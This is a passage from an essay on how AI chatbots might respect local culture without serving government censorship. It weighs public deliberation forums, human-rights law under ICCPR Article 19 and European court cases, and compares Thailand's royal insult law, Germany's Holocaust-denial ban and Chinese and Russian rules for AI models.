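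For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests, then compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's own rules. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in subjects such as political and sexual content. A third of the participants lived in the United States and all had to read English, which leaves out most of the people cultural adaptation is meant to help. OpenAI looked for preferences the participants shared, left the disagreements for later research, and decided in internal review which changes to adopt. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

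A forum that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2024 did better on language and geography. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. They read background material, met in small groups and questioned experts. About 1,000 others answered the same surveys without joining the discussions, so the researchers could see what the discussions had changed. Participants preferred to actively choose whether an AI agent should remember their habits rather than accept a default.

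A second forum, in November 2025, asked 503 people in India and the United States directly about cultural tailoring. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, but wanted the agent to ask users about their preferences rather than infer them from location or language. This is a problem for both a value mandate and a Californian default, since neither involves asking the user.

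The companies still decide whether to adopt the results of these forums. They help pay for the forums and choose the subjects. Saudi participants may also have been careful about what they said.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a better way to handle disagreement, using a Danish national model as their example. Each rule in the model's constitution would carry one of three labels:

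- *settled*, if people agree after discussion, or if the rule rests on human rights;
- *contested*, if a group of people still disagrees on a question of values after informed discussion;
- *underdetermined*, if the drafters deliberately leave the matter open, for example because the laws of two countries conflict.

For a contested rule, the constitution prints the minority's version beside the majority's, with equal standing and a record of who proposed it and why. Anyone can then see whether the same group is repeatedly in the minority.

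This is far more honest than an official list that everyone supposedly accepts. But as Beltoft and colleagues admit, somebody has to design the procedure before anyone can authorise it. Their rules also require that a dissent belong to a constituency, so a person who dissents alone gets no minority text. They have tested the idea only in a simulation, not with real Danes. The simulated constitution stayed stable with half of the citizens acting in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the committee acted in good faith.

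### Local custom and questions about the government

None of these methods requires a model to avoid politics. Wedgwood and colleagues asked 101 questions, twenty of them about democracy, governance and public authority. When GPT-5.4 had to predict how people in each country would respond, it gave a usable answer to 96.7 per cent of all the questions. Even if every missing answer was to one of those twenty, it answered about five in six of them. Predicting attitudes to democracy is easier than describing a minister's corruption, but the Oversight Board tested something closer to the second task, and two models did not refuse any of it.

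A chatbot for Thai users could use the respectful titles that Thais expect for their king and explain why many people revere him. It could also explain the law against insulting him and the protests against that law. The protesters are Thai too, so leaving them out would make the chatbot less accurate about Thailand without making it more faithful to Thai culture.

Good local advice sometimes has to include what the government has failed to do. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* credits India's community health workers with knowing what health information people can get, how they look for it and what obstacles they face. If a diabetic woman asks where to get insulin and the public clinic in her village has had none since March, a chatbot adapted to her circumstances would tell her about the shortage. The health ministry might object to that answer more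 than to any foreign opinion about family life.

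## How to tell pluralism from government control

A health ministry that wanted a chatbot to keep quiet about an empty clinic could hide its motive by saying that people in its country do not air complaints in front of strangers. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), a commentary on AI governance, the philosopher of technology Pak-Hang Wong describes two forms of this kind of excuse. A government can claim that the local culture lacks some value, such as privacy, so nobody there misses it. Or it can claim that the culture holds a conflicting value, for example that state intervention is good.

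People usually answer such excuses by appealing to human rights, but Pak-Hang Wong does not think that is enough. He argues that people who want human rights to govern AI have neglected cultural diversity, and that their approach needs an account of cultural values for philosophical and practical reasons. The Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) takes up the argument in a paper on global AI ethics. He agrees that cultures may weigh privacy differently, and he favours a pluralism in which people find common ground through continuing dialogue rather than fixing it in advance. He also insists that cultural difference must not become an excuse, and warns that nationalism makes the dialogue harder because it stresses borders and separation.

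Someone who accepts all this still needs a way to recognise when an appeal to culture is an excuse for government control. Evidence that an outsider can check is a better guide than an official's sincerity, since the official may believe the excuse.

### Five things to check

One test is who wrote the list of values and whether the people it describes can contest it. Dictionary editors are unelected, but readers who use a word differently can say so, and the next edition may change. Sen and Narayan argued that anyone who describes a tradition selects from it. A selective list is therefore weak evidence of government control. Punishing people for disputing the selection is much better evidence, because an accurate description would not need that protection.

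It also matters whether the restricted content concerns shared custom or criticism of rulers. A custom of respecting the old applies to all old people, so it does not explain a rule that protects only ministers. A rule's benefit to rulers is weak evidence of control, because some genuine customs honour people in office, such as standing when a judge enters. A rule indicates control when it stops people from discussing how rulers use their power.

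Another check is to change one feature of a case and see whether the restriction disappears. When Liu and colleagues changed only the country in a request, the Chinese models refused far less often. A defender can answer that customs differ between countries, so it also helps to remove whatever offends the custom while keeping the political content. The authorities were probably protecting the custom if they then drop their objection, but not if they still object.

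Minorities, such as Tibetans in China, should also be able to speak for themselves. If a government demands respect for cultural difference abroad but suppresses it at home, sovereignty explains its behaviour better than culture does. The same check applies to minorities who share the majority's language and religion. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) classifies a chatbot's answer as relativist if it points to religious and cultural variation in opinion and urges respect for it. A gay man who asks for help and is told to respect his neighbours' views learns what most people around him think, but he belongs to the culture too. Every rule disappoints somebody, so a rule can pass this check without giving him what he wants, as long as he can object to it.

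The last check is whether the criteria are public and open to appeal. Officials can easily publish a criterion if it really is "politeness to elders", but publishing it is awkward if the real criterion is whether something embarrasses the government. An appeal makes officials give a reason for a particular decision, which others can compare with the reason they gave in public.

None of these checks is enough alone, because a cruel law may be public and a harmless charity may have no appeals procedure. The checks also concern only the claim of authority, so a rule that passes them all may still be unjust.

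### The test in the covenant

International law contains a stricter version of several of these checks. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A chatbot has no rights under the covenant, but its users do. Under Article 19(3) a state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

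1. *Legality.* The restriction is provided by law.
2. *Legitimate aim.* It protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. *Necessity.* It is necessary for that aim, and proportionate to it.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, explained these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011). The comment carries considerable authority as an interpretation, but it does not bind states as the covenant does. The Committee requires a law to be precise enough for people to know how to behave, and it forbids laws that give officials unfettered discretion (paragraph 25). It also rules out restrictions based on traditional, religious or other customary law (paragraph 24), though a legislature may still pass a law that protects a custom.

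The list of aims is closed and includes neither culture nor the nation's image, so a government that wants to protect its culture will usually have to argue that it is protecting morals. Paragraph 32 requires states to base restrictions for the sake of morals on "principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition" and to understand those restrictions in the light of universal rights and non-discrimination. A government could not ban praise of alcohol merely because one religion's scripture condemns drinking. It would need a broader basis, such as the concern about drunkenness that many traditions share.

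This rule is sensible for a country with several religions, but the Committee does not say how many traditions are enough, or what a country should do if nearly everyone in it follows the same one. A very strict reading would stop such a country from protecting its morals at all, which can't be what the Committee meant. But the rule would exclude almost nothing if read loosely, because a skilled lawyer can find a second tradition to support most prohibitions.

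The necessity condition is more useful for telling pluralism from government control. The state must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat (paragraph 35), and must choose the least intrusive means that would work (paragraph 34). One of the Committee's examples of cultural protection comes from Quebec, where the law required commercial signs to be in French. The Committee held that a ban on advertising in one language fails if the state could protect the threatened language in some other way. It did not dispute that French speakers had something worth protecting, but it doubted that banning English from commercial signs was the only way to protect it.

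Criticism of government gets special protection. A state may never use Article 19(3) to justify silencing people who advocate multi-party democracy or human rights (paragraph 23). It also must not block a website solely because the site criticises the government or the political system (paragraph 43).

### Local difference with an outside judge

European states have more room than this on moral questions. In the early 1970s an English court convicted Richard Handyside for publishing *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for readers aged twelve to eighteen with frank passages about sex, and ordered his stock destroyed. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the judges found no uniform European conception of morals and thought national authorities were usually better placed than an international court to decide what morals require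 in their own country. States therefore have a *margin of appreciation*, a range within which they may reach different answers. But the judges said this margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", and that the Court gives the final ruling.

Handyside argued that morals were a pretext and that the authorities wanted to silence a small publisher whose politics they disliked. To assess this claim, the Court looked at what the authorities had left alone. He had issued a revised edition that changed the passages the English judges found most corrupting but kept the anti-authoritarian ones, in some cases in stronger terms, and the authorities let it circulate. The Court found this hard to reconcile with a political intrigue. By thirteen votes to one, it found no violation of his freedom of expression.

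That reasoning about the pretext is convincing, but the result shows how generous the margin can be. Translations of the book circulated freely in most member states of the Council of Europe, and no Scottish court convicted anyone over it, although Scottish teenagers were presumably as vulnerable to its influence as English ones.

The margin is much narrower for political speech. In *Mortensen v. Denmark*, a Danish court had punished a man for a post calling a well-known anti-Islam politician a Nazi and ordered him to delete it, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025). The European Court found a violation. Solicitors Journal's *Mortensen v Denmark* reports that the Court reasoned that the post bore on a debate about the limits of free speech, and that the politician was notorious for testing those limits. European doctrine thus already distinguishes custom from criticism of political figures,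 and gives states latitude mostly over custom.

The UN Human Rights Committee says in paragraph 36 that it does not use a margin of appreciation to assess freedom of expression, but *Application of the Margin of Appreciation Doctrine in Freedom of Expression* argues that the Committee has used the doctrine implicitly. The larger contrast is with the governments at Bangkok in 1993, which asked for something like the margin without the supervision. Asia still has no regional human rights court to provide that supervision.

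### Four cases and a comparison

The community model in the table is an imagined chatbot that a charity like Te Hiku Media might build from recordings its own speakers gave it. The table includes Germany for comparison with Thailand because both countries punish speech for reasons that depend heavily on their history.

| | China's duty | Russia's status check | Community model | Thailand's Article 112 | Germany's ban on Holocaust denial |
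|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people contest the values? | No; the party defines them | Barely; the president decreed them | Yes, and they can leave | Proposing a change has led to prosecution | Yes, through ordinary politics |
| Custom or criticism of rulers? | Largely rulers | Depends on the reference answers | Custom, mostly | Both | Neither; it protects victims |
| What happens when one feature changes? | Refusals fall sharply for places abroad | Nobody can test this yet | Untested | Removing the insult does not remove the penalty | Removing the Nazi comparison does |
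| Do minorities keep a voice? | Poorly | Unclear | Young speakers may lose out | Opponents of the law risk prison | The law protects a minority |
| Public criteria and appeal? | In part; keyword lists are secret | Public tasks in the draft; no outside panel | Depends on the charity | Public law, but courts rarely grant bail | Public law, with several courts |
| Article 19(3) | Fails | Turns on how the state uses the status | Hardly applies | Fails | Doubtful |

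China's duty does badly throughout. On a generous reading, the items about violence and pornography would pass, and any government may have them. But three of the eight items listed under values protect state power, and companies cannot challenge the official meaning of the values. "Harming the nation's image" is not among the covenant's permitted aims, and it is too vague for a company to know what is prohibited. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so China is not bound by its full obligations. This affects who can complain, but not what the duty protects.

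The Russian check is harder to assess because, under the published plans, no model will face it before March 2027. Developers who don't want the status can ignore the check, but it could still impede free expression. Paragraph 41 of the UN Human Rights Committee's comment addresses a similar situation, requiring states to take care that media subsidies do not have that effect. The check would have it if the government reserved schools for approved models and marked models down for accurate answers about the war. Once a model is approved, outsiders could test it by asking how a conscript may lawfully refuse to serve in Russia, and then in Finland. If the model explained the Finnish rules fully but was vague about the Russian ones, service to one's country as a value would be a poor explanation for the difference.

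A community model passes most of the checks easily because the charity has little power. Speakers can argue with the charity, and if they lose they can record their voices for somebody else. The model could still fail, and would raise the same suspicions as a state's, if the elders who reviewed its training data removed the way young people talk, or if the chatbot helped users criticise every organisation except the charity. Article 19 is aimed at states, so the covenant has little direct application here. The charity differs from a state in scale and force, so if the government made the charity's chatbot compulsory in schools, the charity would need proper rules and a way to appeal.

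### Thailand and Germany

Thailand is a hard case because many Thais revere their king, and a law against insulting him could be an honest expression of that. Article 112 of the criminal code punishes anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir-apparent or the regent with three to fifteen years in prison, according to *The unsayable* (2026) by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups. We learn little by imagining the same law protecting another country's king, because people can revere their own king without caring about anyone else's.

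Thailand's response to politicians who tried to change Article 112, its royal insult law, tells us more than its punishment of the insults themselves. The Move Forward party promised to change the law and won the 2023 election, but a Senate appointed by the former military government kept it out of power, according to EFE's *La reforma de la ley de lesa majestad queda fuera del debate*. In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the campaign to amend the law was an attempt to abolish democracy with the king as head of state, and in August it dissolved the party. In April 2026 the Supreme Court accepted a case that could ban 44 of the party's politicians from politics for life for sponsoring the bill, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2026).

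Introducing a bill in parliament is one of the most polite ways to criticize a law. It is political but insults no one, yet it is still punished. A law against insulting the king may protect a custom, but punishing people who want to amend it protects the law itself. In February, a Bangkok court also sentenced the activist Pimsiri Petchnamrob to 32 months, partly for repeating a UN expert's view that such laws have no place in a democratic country, according to Human Rights Watch.

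A defender could fairly reply that many democracies put some principles beyond the reach of politics, and that Germany's constitution lets judges ban parties that set out to destroy the democratic order. But amending Article 112 would not abolish the Thai monarchy. Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which are also monarchies, were among the countries that urged Thailand to review or amend the law at a UN hearing on 9 November 2026, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Article 112 and the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Thai authorities defend the law as a matter of national security, EFE reports, so under the Committee's standard they must show a direct and immediate connection between each statement and a threat. More than half of the documented cases since November 2020 arose from what people posted online, and many of these posts seem unlikely to have endangered the state.

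FIDH reports that courts have refused bail in these cases over 90 per cent of the time since 2024. CIVICUS Lens' *Thailand* (2026) reports that an amnesty for political offences that took effect this August excludes Article 112. This doesn't make Thai reverence false, but it means nobody can learn how widespread it is by counting the people who express it in public.

Germany's ban on trivialising the Holocaust looks similar at first, because it also punishes speech and its defenders also appeal to the country's particular history. In November 2020 a Munich man, Patrick Hahn, posted a picture on Facebook that showed the gate of Auschwitz below a drawing of a gate reading "Vaccination sets you free". German courts convicted him under the ban and fined him 1,800 euros. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in *Hahn v. Germany* (2025), accepting a country's history as a reason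 for a different standard. It said that states which experienced the Nazi horrors may have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from them.

Hahn's case ought to make anyone uneasy, because he was criticising government policy. But the Bavarian judges said people must tolerate even exaggerated and polemical criticism in a public debate, and that only the comparison with the camps went too far. If he had called compulsory vaccination tyranny, he would almost certainly have been left alone. Germans may also campaign to repeal the ban, which most clearly separates their position from that of the 44 Thai politicians.

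Even so, Germany does not clearly comply with the covenant. Under paragraph 49 of General comment 34, laws that penalise opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant unless the restriction meets the conditions of Article 19(3) or the covenant requires it as a ban on incitement. Germany can answer that its judges look for a danger to public peace. But in Hahn's case they found only that a heated climate raised the risk of violence, which is weaker than a direct and immediate connection.

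The European Court of Human Rights has also been inconsistent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, observes that the Court seldom analyses actual harm in Holocaust denial cases, but applied a different standard when a Turkish politician denied the Armenian genocide in Switzerland. The outcome therefore depends on which genocide is denied. The Court justifies this by history, since the German state carried out the Holocaust, while Switzerland had no comparable link to the Armenian genocide. This is a respectable reason, but it relies on the history of particular countries, and Asian governments can fairly point that out.

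### Objections

A critic might say that this whole exercise makes Westerners the judges. The nine countries that asked Thailand to amend or abolish its law in November were Canada, Mexico and seven European countries. Pak-Hang Wong makes a related point, that human rights may not apply straightforwardly outside the West. *Whose responsibility?*, a review from an African perspective, reports many scholars' complaint that AI ethics presents fairness, transparency and privacy as universal when these principles often come from Western liberal traditions. They also object that it leaves out values such as *Ubuntu*, an emphasis on humanity and interconnectedness.

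This objection is partly right. Proportionality involves weighing, and a judge who grew up in Oslo may put too little weight on harmony without noticing. The five checks are less open to the objection because most of them depend on what people inside the country can do. Thai voters backed a party that wanted to change the law, and a Thai researcher can change a city's name in a prompt as easily as a Norwegian can. The standards also don't simply favor the West, since Germany fails on a strict reading of paragraph 49. The part of the objection that still holds is a good reason to have more African and Asian judges, and perhaps an Asian court.

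Elected majorities also silence people, which is a problem for Kausikan's defence that voters can remove a government they dislike. The German parliament was elected, as are the governments of India and Turkey. An election determines who may make the rules for now, but it doesn't show that the losers agree with the values in them, and it is no evidence of pluralism if the winners can stop the losers from arguing for a change. So the checks apply equally to democracies. Thailand doesn't fit this objection well, because voters there chose the party that wanted more freedom and unelected bodies stopped it.

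Unaccountable authorship counts against companies as well as the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI decides in internal review which of the public's preferences to adopt, and nobody in Jordan voted for the attitudes to religion that a Californian model brings. A company cannot imprison its critics, and users can switch to a rival, but switching makes little difference if the rivals were all trained on much the same text. The covenant is relevant here too. In paragraph 40 the Committee asks states to prevent undue dominance by private media groups, and chatbots increasingly serve the same function as media.

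The checks are also easy to apply to companies. A researcher could ask a chatbot for a leaflet criticising its own developer's labour practices, then ask for the same leaflet about a competitor. Governments are right to worry about the results. But a ministry doesn't gain citizens' consent because a company failed to get its users' consent, and a value mandate may leave people with AI values set by both a company and a ministry, neither of which they chose for that role.

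Finally, one rule can protect a custom and a ruler at once. The Turkish court order against Grok's posts, for example, covered insults to both religion and President Erdoğan. The order was both cultural and political, so classifying it as a whole doesn't help. It is more useful to identify the narrowest rule that would protect the custom, and then see what else the actual rule restricts. The Turkish order would be easy to divide, because the judges could have dealt with the posts about religion separately and left the posts about Erdoğan alone.

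Thailand's king cannot be divided in this way, since the person people revere is also the head of state, but the law can treat personal insults to him differently from discussion of the monarchy. Parliament could keep a modest penalty for gross personal insult, allow defendants bail and the defence of truth, and leave everyone free to discuss the monarchy's powers, its budget and Article 112 itself. Thais who revere the king would lose very little under such a law.
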